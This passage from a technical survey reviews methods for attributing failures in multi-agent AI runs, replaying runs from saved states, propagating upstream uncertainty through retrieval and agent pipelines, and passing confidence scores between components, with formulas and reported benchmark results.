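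With this control in place, probes could still decode an arrow's direction from the model, although Qwen3-VL's own answers were right only 53.9% of the time (chance was 50%). On these diagrams, information about arrows was weak in the encoder, and much of it became easier to decode in the language model, at the words naming the target. The encoder may have spread the information over several patches, and a probe that reads one patch at a time would miss it.

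Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probes find. They substituted an uninformative average for the vectors that the probes could read, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing the same number of random vectors. Near the end of the encoder, replacing the readable vectors reduced accuracy on an object's shape by 55.7 points more than the random replacement did. It made almost no difference for arrow direction, but accuracy there was already close to chance and had little room to fall. Destroying information is therefore a poor way to test whether a model uses it in the cases the model gets wrong. Strengthening access to the information, as Veikherman and colleagues did, is more informative in those cases because it can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

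### Reading the log of a failed run

Agents log their actions and tool results, so another model can read the log of a failed run and identify what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark most of this work builds on. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. The paper's methods identified the right step in 25.5% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

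Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer, hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.9%. These systems have 5.7 agents on average, so 59.8% is well above random guessing. But the model often named the right agent and attributed the failure to something other than that agent's decisive mistake, and repairing a component requires knowing what the mistake was.

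Newer models haven't solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) tested three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by giving them logs one step at a time. They identified the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and on the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy doesn't rise consistently with model size.

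High scores can be just as misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they examined. Most of these agents had stopped too early. None of their actions had made the goal unreachable, so by convention the step where they gave up was labeled as the cause. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had a decisive step that replaying the run could confirm, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the log's content. The methods they tested did not beat that rule on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly did on other data.

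A step is decisive if correcting it would have prevented the failure, but a model that only reads a log never tests the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a log alone isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a finding from MAST, a list of 14 failure types, that failures to verify results are also frequent in successful runs.

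### Replaying the run

The alternative is to restore the agent's environment to an earlier moment, change one thing and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to score diagnoses. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. A second model read the log of a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish, five times over. The score is the success rate minus a placebo:

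$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Here $a'$ is the replacement for the agent's original action $a_t$ at step $t$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th continuation succeeds. The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the software restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

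The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on 62 failures, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. They may require correcting several mistakes, which a single replacement can't do.

Accepting only one step as the cause of a failure can be unfair when repairs at different steps can work. In one failure, an agent had paid a customer compensation, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one for the placebo at that step. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo there. Both repairs sometimes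 worked, but a benchmark that accepted only step 43 would count the other as wrong. Across all failures, ranking the models by how often they chose the most popular step had a correlation of only 0.43 with ranking them by how well their repairs worked.

So replay is a better standard for judging attributions, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds causes better, because all 13 models chose their repairs by reading the log. There is less evidence for replay as a method of diagnosis. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, reruns a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, using Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation relies on artificial cases with known causes.

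Replay also has to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more frequent. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and saving that position removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead of an agent, and the final scores never changed, so it is unclear how much such differences would matter in practice. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using an environment without randomness and checking that every earlier result is reproduced exactly.

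Even with an exact copy, one has to decide what to repair. If a wrong tool result has already led an agent to refund a customer, correcting that result in the log leaves the refund in place. Measuring the full effect of the tool's error requires starting the replay before the tool returned its result. This may be impossible outside a simulation, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Reading the log may then be the only option.

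A model that can identify a faulty component when told that the answer was wrong won't necessarily have low confidence without that information. Canale and Soulis showed four of the models the same failed runs as they unfolded, without revealing the outcome, and let each replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs to 30.6 when it supervised them live. The other three showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

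## Calculating how upstream uncertainty affects the final answer

Replaying a failed run shows whether a different upstream output would have changed the answer, but a system can do a similar calculation before anyone knows whether its answer is right. It computes an answer from each output the upstream component might have produced, then weights each answer by the probability of the output it came from. The final confidence then depends on upstream uncertainty, even if the downstream model is certain of its answer every time.

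### Summing over the alternatives

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a possible upstream output and $y$ a possible answer. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z)$$

The upstream component supplies $p(z \mid x)$ and the downstream model supplies $p(y \mid z)$. (If the downstream model also sees the question, the second factor is $p(y \mid z, x)$.)

Suppose a retriever finds three pages about Manchester United's stadium and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the right page to answer from. A language model assigns probability 1 to Old Trafford when it reads the first or third page, and probability 1 to Wembley when it reads the second. A system that reads only the first page therefore reports Old Trafford with zero entropy. Weighting the answer from each page by that page's probability gives Old Trafford 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and Wembley 0.3, an entropy of 0.88 bits.

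The total splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, H(Y \mid z) + I(Y; Z \mid x)$$

The sum is the average uncertainty that remains within each upstream output, and the mutual information measures how much the answers based on different outputs disagree. In the example, the model is certain of its answer whichever page it reads, so all 0.88 bits come from retrieval. If it were only 90% sure of its answer from each page, the total would be 0.925 bits, with 0.469 from uncertainty within the pages and 0.456 from disagreement between them. About half of the uncertainty would then remain even if it were known which page to trust.

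Uncertainty about the pages matters only if it affects the answer. The entropy of the retriever's choice is 1.49 bits, but some of this is uncertainty between the first and third pages, which lead to the same answer. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally, about driving and aviation systems, that a module's uncertainty measure has meaning only in the context of how the rest of the system uses it.

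Putting all three pages in one prompt is a different calculation. The language model produces a single distribution from all the text, and that distribution need not assign Wembley 30%. It may be better than the sum, for example if the model uses the fact that the second page describes a cup final, but the model can't use the retriever's probabilities unless the system passes them on.

Many retrievers don't produce probabilities. BM25, for example, produces relevance scores. A common way to convert scores $s_i$ into weights is to make each weight proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$, where developers have to choose $T$. If the three pages score 12, 11 and 10, the entropy of the final answer is 0.92 bits with $T = 10$ and 0.27 bits with $T = 1/3$. The choice of $T$ limits how accurate the calculation can be, so developers would have to check their choice against questions with known answers.

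Badly calibrated weights can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose that pages with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the right ones 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Old Trafford should then have a probability of 40%, but the system assigns it 70% and chooses it. Making the language model better at reading pages wouldn't correct this.

### Sampling through a pipeline

With ten alternatives at each of three stages, the full sum has 1,000 terms. Finkel, Manning and Ng avoided computing such a sum in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006). They studied pipelines for annotating language, in which one program might work out the grammar of a sentence and another might use this to label who did what to whom. Such pipelines usually passed on only the most probable analysis. Finkel and colleagues instead drew an analysis at random according to its probability, ran the next stage on it, repeated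 the whole process, and chose the final output by majority vote.

The share of samples that give each answer estimates the sum, but a few samples can miss the disagreement. In the stadium example, three samples all give the same answer 37% of the time, which makes the estimated entropy zero. With ten samples, this happens 3% of the time.

### Letting uncertainty through in one direction

Evidence available downstream can also change the probability of an upstream output. If the language model has good evidence that Manchester United don't play at Wembley, the second page is less likely to be the right one, and a full Bayesian calculation lowers its weight. This helps if the downstream model is sound, but a flawed downstream model can make a good upstream estimate worse.

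Statisticians have a method for preventing this, called *cutting feedback*. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, illustrates it with data on human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, from 13 countries. The first module estimates the infection rates $\varphi$ from surveys $D_1$. The second uses cancer registries $D_2$ to estimate $\theta$, which describes how steeply cancer rises with infection, on the speculative assumption that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises in a straight line. The full Bayesian result and the cut version are

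$$p(\theta, \varphi \mid D_1, D_2) = p(\theta \mid \varphi, D_2)\, p(\varphi \mid D_1, D_2)$$

$$p^*(\theta, \varphi) = p(\theta \mid \varphi, D_2)\, p(\varphi \mid D_1)$$

Only the last factor differs. In the full version, the cancer data can shift the estimated infection rates so that they fit the straight line better. In the cut version, the infection rates depend only on the surveys. Uncertainty about them still reaches the second module, as *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) points out, because

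$$p^*(\theta) = \int p(\theta \mid \varphi, D_2)\, p(\varphi \mid D_1)\, d\varphi$$

This is the sum over alternatives again, with an integral because infection rates are continuous.

The versions with and without the cut gave ranges for the slope that barely overlapped. Plummer calculated the cut version by drawing many sets of infection rates, fitting the second module to each, and pooling the results. The slope varied much more between sets than within them, so nearly all of its uncertainty came from the infection rates. Fitting the module to a single best estimate of those rates would have left that uncertainty out.

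The quick algorithm for cut models in OpenBUGS, a widely used statistics program, proved unreliable. Plummer ran it with three sampling methods that should have agreed, and it converged to three different distributions.

A pipeline that only passes samples forward already works like a cut model. This suits systems whose parts come from different developers. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists modular development as one reason for cutting and protection from a flawed module as another. But feedback sometimes reveals an upstream error. In the clinic example, the patient's record lowered confidence in a transcribed 7 from 95% to about 50%. A strict cut would leave the probability of a 7 at 95%. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) proposes a compromise that reduces the second module's influence on the first instead of removing it.

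### Intervals that cover the whole chain

All of these calculations need probabilities from the upstream component. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses errors measured on labelled data. It extends conformal prediction to a system in which an upstream module $\hat{f}$ estimates depth maps from photographs, and a downstream module $\hat{g}$ uses two depth maps to estimate how much two views of a building overlap.

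They assumed that developers have photographs with true depth maps, and true depth maps with true overlaps, but no photographs with true overlaps. For a photograph pair $x$ with true depth maps $z$ and true overlap $y$, the two errors are

$$U = |\hat{g}(\hat{f}(x)) - \hat{g}(z)|, \qquad W = |\hat{g}(z) - y|$$

$U$ is how far the upstream module's mistakes move the final estimate, and $W$ is the downstream module's error when its input is correct. The system's total error is at most $U + W$. Suppose that $U$ is below 0.3 in 95% of cases and $W$ is below 0.2 in 95% of cases. Each limit fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time, and the estimate is then within 0.5 of the truth. This is true however the two errors are related. In general, if $Q_\beta$ is the value that an error stays below with probability $\beta$, then

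$$Q_{0.9}(U + W) \leq \min_{0.9 \leq \beta \leq 1} \left[ Q_\beta(U) + Q_{1.9 - \beta}(W) \right]$$

The minimum gives the narrowest interval that this argument allows. In a second version, Gong and colleagues grouped similar depth maps and calculated a separate width for each group. With a target of 90%, the results on 5,000 test cases were:

| Basis for the interval | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
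|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only, first method | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Downstream module only, second method | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Both modules | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Both modules, grouped | 90.8% | 1.22 |
| Labelled data for the whole system | 90.9% | 1.14 |

Both downstream-only methods were designed to handle changes in a module's inputs, but they failed badly. The downstream module's output could be correct for the depth maps it received but wrong for the actual building.

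An interval 1.22 wide rules out very little, because an overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1. Even labelled data for the whole system gave an interval 1.14 wide, which suggests that the system itself was poor (its downstream module had trained on only 500 examples). The narrow intervals rule out more, but they miss the true value about three quarters of the time.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If new cases resemble both labelled sets, at least 90% of all intervals should contain the truth, but the share could be much lower for dark photographs. Grouping may help, but it relies on approximate matches between the two datasets, and Gong and colleagues found that too many groups pushed coverage below the target.

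The method works even when the upstream module reports no uncertainty, because $U$ compares the module's output with the truth. A module that is confidently wrong in the labelled data therefore widens the interval. The method requires a numerical answer and a correct version of each upstream output, which exists for depth maps but not for retrievers, since there is no single correct set of pages to return.

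### Changing what the system searches for

For retrieval, one can change the search and see whether the answer survives. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this with a method called R2C, for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. The system first answers the question normally. R2C then makes ten more attempts, each with one random change:

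- It rewords a search query from the original attempt.
- It tells the model to treat the information found so far as unhelpful and search again.
- It has the model check the final answer against the documents, and start a new line of reasoning if the answer fails.

After the change, the system continues as usual. The confidence is the share of attempts that end in the original answer, so seven out of ten gives 70%.

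They tested R2C on five such systems and three sets of questions, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It reached an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.767 for the best alternative, which asks the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy averaged 0.575, and predictive entropy 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Among methods that rerun some or all of the reasoning, those that found more documents did better:

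| What changes between attempts | Different documents found | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reasoning after the last search | 5.8 | 0.706 |
| Everything, starting from the question | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Everything after a random step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| One deliberate change, then everything after it (R2C) | 24.7 | 0.820 |

This fits the idea that keeping the documents fixed hides the retriever's contribution, but four methods aren't enough to establish it, especially because R2C also makes the model reconsider its reasoning.

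A retriever normally returns the same pages for the same query, so R2C has to create the alternative attempts. It gives them equal weight whether or not the system would ever have searched that way, so they are not samples from $p(z \mid x)$. A score of 70% therefore indicates how fragile an answer is, and it needs calibration before it can be treated as a probability.

### Combining the steps of an agent

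An agent may be unsure which query to write and then sure of the answer that it bases on the results. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, therefore combine the uncertainties $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of all $n$ steps into one score $S$, giving each step a weight $w_i$:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1 u_1)^2 + (w_2 u_2)^2 + \dots + (w_n u_n)^2}{n}}$$

If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the last step alone gives 0.2, while the formula gives 0.49 with all weights set to 1. Raising the middle weight to 3 gives 1.40, which is above 1, so the result is a score and not a probability.

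The weights depend on how far a step seems to have strayed from the question and how well the tool's result fits the action that requested it. In the main version, a statistical model trained on hand-labelled examples uses these measurements to estimate whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or badly off course.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the weights. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, combining all steps with equal weights gave 0.584, and SAUP gave 0.787. A version that used the measurements directly as weights, and so needed no hand-labelled data, gave 0.755, and it was better than the trained version for the 70-billion-parameter model. But for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, equal weights were slightly better than trained ones, at 0.782 and 0.778.

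Each $u_i$ measures how unsure the language model is of what it writes. A tool's result affects the weights only through how relevant it appears, which helps when a search returns something off the subject. It wouldn't help with the altered results that named Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor, because they fit the query.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from the entropy split instead. If $a_t$ is the agent's decision at step $t$, then

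$$H(a_t \mid x) = H(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, x) + I(a_t; a_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty given its earlier decisions, and the second is the uncertainty it inherits from them. This is the same split as in the example with three pages, with earlier decisions in place of pages.

Measuring the inherited uncertainty directly would require following every alternative at every step. UProp samples ten decisions at each step but follows only one, and it repeats the whole run ten times, so a five-step task takes 500 sampled decisions. It estimates the effect of the nine decisions it doesn't follow from how much their wording differs from the chosen one. If all ten are almost identical, the estimate of inherited uncertainty is close to zero.

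Duan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if similar enough decisions lead to similar next steps. This assumption can fail in practice, because the queries "Manchester United stadium" and "Manchester City stadium" differ by one word but lead to different stadiums. Two queries with different wording may also find the same page.

Across five models working in a Linux system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for averaging predictive entropy over the steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's score on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. The 2.3-point gain over averaging entropy is probably a fairer measure of what the method adds, because UProp without its inherited part did worse than averaging entropy for four of the five models.

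### Multiplying reliabilities

Developers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. Five steps that are each right 95% of the time give $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. This is the chance that every step is right if each 95% was measured on cases where all the earlier steps were right. If each step was measured separately, multiplying assumes that the errors are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if all five always fail together.

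The final answer can be right more often than that, because later steps may correct earlier mistakes. If errors are independent and the system corrects half of them at each step, its reliability rises to $0.975^5 = 0.88$.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, extend the product to groups of agents and allow for some correction. Let $u_v$ be the chance that agent $v$ makes a mistake of its own, $r_p$ the chance that an earlier agent $p$ is wrong, and $\alpha_{pv}$ the chance that $v$ accepts what $p$ wrote if it is wrong. An agent's output is right only if it makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong message, so

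$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v) \prod_p (1 - \alpha_{pv}\, r_p)$$

In one of their examples, four painters work three eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 189. Two agents divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third correctly answered 189. A fourth agent, which summarized their work, chose 47.25 with an uncertainty of only 0.10. It reported accepting the first two agents' work at 0.90 and the third's at 0.30. The agents' own uncertainties were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so

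$$r = 1 - 0.90 \times (1 - 0.18)(1 - 0.27)(1 - 0.015) = 0.469$$

The final uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.469, as it should for a wrong answer. However, the formula doesn't account for the agents' disagreement. If the third agent had also answered 47.25 with the same reported values, the result would still be 0.469.

The rule can also overstate the risk when agents agree. Suppose two agents, each wrong 20% of the time, give the same answer, and a third accepts it without adding an error. The formula gives $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If the two always make the same mistakes, the risk is 0.20. If their errors are independent, agreement makes the answer more credible, and the risk is at most 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.06. The rule counts each message as a separate chance of contamination, which fits agents that supply different facts better than agents that solve the same problem.

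Even so, it usually improved the ranking of answers. Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents on arithmetic, medical and programming questions, and the median AUROC gain for final answers was 7.3% of the original value. When Qwen3-8B agents answered medical questions in a chain, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791. AUROC fell in a few combinations. For example, when a Gemma 3 summarizer combined the other agents' work on arithmetic questions, the AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.535 to 0.498. Overstating every risk to a similar degree would have little effect on these scores, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

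The true $\alpha_{pv}$ isn't observable while the system runs, so each agent reports how much it relied on each message. When an earlier agent was wrong, the next one repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest reported reliance and 97% of those with the highest. But setting every $\alpha_{pv}$ to 1 lowered AUROC by only 0.3 to 4.4 points, so most of the improvement must come from including the earlier agents' uncertainty rather than from weighting it by reliance.

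The methods for agents and retrieval differ in what they need and in how much they reveal about the source of the uncertainty:

| Method | What it needs | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| R2C | Final answers from repeated runs with new searches | Nothing; retrieval and reasoning share one score |
| SAUP | Token probabilities and the text of every step; hand-labelled steps for the trained version | Nothing in the final score |
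| UProp | Token probabilities from repeated runs, with several alternatives at each step | Uncertainty at the current step and uncertainty from earlier decisions |
| PropUQ-MAS | A confidence from each agent, and its reported reliance on each message | Each agent's own risk and the risk from earlier agents |

Both parts of UProp's uncertainty estimate measure uncertainty about the language model's decisions, so neither corresponds to a tool. PropUQ-MAS comes closest to attributing uncertainty to individual components, but the shares it assigns are only as accurate as the agents' reported confidence.

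### Errors that every alternative shares

If all three stadium pages copied the same false claim about Wembley, the sum would give Wembley 100% and the disagreement would be zero. The answer would be wrong even if the weights were perfectly calibrated to which page is best.

Repeated searches have the same weakness if they all use one collection. The R2C experiments searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. If someone asked such a system who manages Manchester United today, every reworded query would retrieve articles from 2018 or earlier, and all ten attempts might return the same former manager.

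UProp explicitly assumes that the environment's response is fixed once the agent has made its decisions. A faulty executor that always returns 442.48 for 48.2 × 7.65 therefore adds no uncertainty, however often the agent repeats the calculation. PropUQ-MAS could include the executor as a separate source of risk, but someone would have to supply its error rate, because the executor doesn't output one.

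Suppose that when all attempts agree on an answer, they share an error 10% of the time. Confidence in those answers should then be 90%, but developers can't find this figure by running more attempts of the same kind. They can estimate it by checking answers against the truth, as Gong and colleagues did to measure upstream errors. They can also add a source that is unlikely to make the same mistake, such as a newer collection or a second calculator, so that at least some shared errors appear as disagreement.

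## Passing upstream uncertainty to the downstream model

Most methods for calculating upstream uncertainty operate outside the language model, which still receives each page or tool result without any measure of the source's confidence. A simpler design includes that confidence in the prompt so the language model can take it into account. Yang and colleagues tried this by adding reliability labels to search results, but the labels barely changed how often models adopted incorrect results. Another experiment was more successful, perhaps because its scores came from the sources themselves.

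### The same evidence with and without its source's confidence

Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, asked language models to classify images from written evidence about them. Each prompt came in two versions with the same evidence, and only one version included the source's confidence in each item. There were three tasks:

| Task | Source of the evidence | Form of the confidence | Gain for text-only models (points) |
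|---|---|---|---|
| Name a bird from 7 to 9 species | People who described its features | "Guessing", "probably" or "definitely" | 1.95 to 7.84 |
| Tell apart parks, office cubicles, supermarkets and coffee shops | BLIP, an older vision-language model | A score from 0 to 1 for how well each attribute matches the photograph | 5.93 to 26.18 |
| Judge whether a skin lesion is malignant | Seven small image classifiers, one for each warning sign | The classifier's probability for its own finding | 0.25 to 9.10 |

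The gains are in macro-F1, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The text-only models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

One of the lesion prompts lists three suspicious signs and four unsuspicious ones, with confidences between 0.81 and 0.98. If these confidences were calibrated and the classifiers' errors were independent, the chance that all seven findings are right would be the product of the confidences, or 0.42. At least one finding would then probably be wrong, but a list without the confidences would give the model no indication of this.

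The largest gain, Qwen3's 26.18 points on scenes, came partly from undoing the harm of listing too many attributes without scores. The prompt listed the ten attributes that BLIP had ranked highest. Without scores, Qwen3's macro-F1 fell from 71.8 with the top five attributes to 60.7 with all ten, presumably because the lower-ranked ones often didn't fit the picture. With scores, it rose from 74.0 to 86.8. Across the three models, going from three attributes to ten turned 18 right answers into wrong ones without scores, but only 7 with scores.

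To check that the models used the numbers themselves, Chatterjee and colleagues put the ten attributes in random order and compared three versions of the prompt:

| Model | No scores | Correct scores | Scores shuffled among the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 39.0 | 65.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 56.3 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 64.4 | 46.9 |

Shuffling removed about two thirds of the gain for Phi-4, three quarters for Qwen3 and all of it for Llama, so the models connected each score to its attribute.

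For two of the models, however, the order of the list mattered more than the scores. When the attributes ran from best match to worst, with no scores, Llama's macro-F1 was 86.5 and Phi-4's was 81.8, both far higher than when the attributes had correct scores but were in random order. A ranked list already passes on confidence, and many retrievers provide one without extra work.

Two small vision-language models, which also saw the image, gained less. On birds, the change ranged from −0.06 to +2.07 points. On scenes, both models were already perfect. On lesions, they gained a little under two points when given all seven findings.

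These results come from fairly small open-weight models and small test sets. The scene task has 80 photographs, so each is worth 1.25 points of accuracy, and the lesion task has 395. The wording of the prompt also matters. Across three output instructions for the lesion task, adding the classifiers' confidence raised macro-F1 in six of the nine combinations of model and wording, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. Replacing the classifiers' findings with correct ones raised the text-only models' macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points, more than adding confidence did for any of them.

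### Better answers without a better confidence signal

To see what the upstream confidence scores could contribute to the language model's own confidence, Chatterjee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from those scores alone whether the final answer was right. On scenes, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen3 and 0.82 for Phi-4. It reached 0.63 to 0.65 on lesions and was close to chance on birds. So on two of the three tasks, the upstream scores contained information about errors in the final answer.

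The downstream model's entropy did not consistently fall when it corrected an answer after receiving the confidences. On lesions that Llama got wrong without the confidences and right with them, its average entropy rose from 0.674 to 0.686 nats, close to the two-option maximum of 0.693. Entropy fell for only 48% of these corrected answers. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, the average also rose, from 0.632 to 0.677.

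With two options, an entropy of 0.674 corresponds to a split of about 60% to 40%, and 0.686 to about 56% to 44%. A model that goes from 60% "malignant" to 56% "not malignant" has corrected its answer and become less certain. That may well be the right response to learning that some of the evidence is unreliable. If the classifiers had been unsure, a low entropy after the correction would be more worrying.

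Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the downstream model's uncertainty does not directly reflect the upstream uncertainty. Their comparison establishes the slightly narrower claim that changes in entropy don't track changes in correctness. A more direct test would check whether entropy is higher on lesions where the classifiers were less sure. Adding the classifiers' confidences may have helped Qwen2-VL's entropy distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among answers whose correctness didn't change, average entropy was 0.241 for both right and wrong answers without the confidences, but 0.269 for right answers and 0.323 for wrong ones with them. For Llama, the gap hardly changed.

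A developer who wants to show users a confidence score therefore shouldn't assume that the downstream model's confidence will reflect upstream uncertainty. It seems safer to train a separate estimator that takes the upstream scores and the downstream confidence as inputs, using answers known to be right or wrong.

### What a score refers to

Such an estimator also deals with a problem that Xia and colleagues emphasize in their survey. They follow uncertainty signals within a single request to a model, between the components of a system, and beyond the system, where people use them. For each signal, they record what it is about, what decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty people take it to express, and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal crosses an interface, even if the number stays the same.

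In one of their examples, an employee asks whether a laptop purchase for a contractor is allowed. The retriever finds rules about employees but little about contractors. The system first uses this poor coverage to decide whether to search again. If it still finds too little, it warns the employee that the policy seems incomplete and that a person should review the request. Repeated cases may then end up in a report on whether the assistant is fit for use, where a measure of the retrieved passages serves as evidence about the whole system.

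A BLIP score, which measures how well a short caption matches a photograph, can also be misread. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the scene is a park. The estimator avoids this mistake by learning from labelled answers how the scores relate to the final answer, but it can only use signals that reach it. Xia and colleagues point out that if a signal is lost between two components, later human oversight can't restore it.

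### Sending internal states

Shi and colleagues argue that even a well-defined confidence number gives the next component too little information. Suppose someone asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The soundtrack has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the upstream agent reports only that Zimmer was born in Germany. The next component could tell from a confidence of 60% that something is doubtful, but not that the question has two possible subjects. It would receive the same number whether the question was ambiguous, which calls for clarification, or the search results were thin, which calls for another search.

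One proposal is to attach part of the upstream model's internal state to its output. The simplest version uses a probe to turn the upstream model's activations into a risk score. A richer version converts them into a few extra vectors for the downstream model's input, and the richest passes the activations directly to the downstream model.

Their main experiment uses the setup described earlier, in which a predictor has to identify the questions on which a small model's 20 sampled answers varied widely in meaning. Here is how well it did with different information:

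| What the predictor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The final answer | 0.618 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| The answer and the upstream model's hidden states | 0.874 |

Hidden states clearly contained more of the relevant information than this particular score, but that doesn't show that one number is too little. The predictor's target was a single number, the entropy of the sampled answers, with a threshold applied. An interface that passed on this entropy would have scored a perfect 1.0, though it would have required sampling 20 answers. The predictor also reduced the hidden states to a single judgment, which a probe could have done upstream before sending the result as an ordinary score. The experiment is therefore good evidence for measuring uncertainty from hidden states, but weaker evidence for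 transmitting them.

The experiment also did not test whether a downstream language model would give better answers if it received hidden states. In a separate comparison, several language models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but this is stronger evidence for passing on some uncertainty signal than for passing on hidden states in particular.

Plain scores have the better evidence so far, since they improved actual classifications in the experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues. Each item of evidence had its own score, so the model could distinguish the doubtful items, which a single score for the whole output wouldn't allow. Scores are also easier to adopt, because passing on hidden states requires access to both models and a way to make the upstream states usable downstream. A human observer or a calculator has no hidden states to send. Shi and colleagues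 acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim that hidden states are always the best choice. Hidden states seem most promising where one developer controls both components and the kind of doubt matters more than the amount.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Two numbers can already distinguish some kinds of doubt. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained vision-language models to describe the picture, state their confidence in the description, reason about the question, state their confidence in the reasoning, and then answer. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

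$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{\text{vis}}\, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

If a model is 30% sure of what it sees and 90% sure of its reasoning, the harmonic mean gives an overall confidence of 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.45. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.60 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the weaker part. But it isn't the probability that both parts are right. If the model is 80% sure of each part, the harmonic mean is 80%, while the chance that both are right would be 64% if they were independent. Training can compensate by adjusting the two numbers until their combination matches accuracy, but then neither number has to be a probability.

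Training the visual confidence requires a target, and nobody had labelled which descriptions were correct. Xiao and colleagues made a substitute from two measurements. One is how much the model's word probabilities change when a mask covers 80% of the image ($D$, a KL divergence). The other is the average entropy of the words in the description ($H$). The target rises with

$$S = \log D - \log H$$

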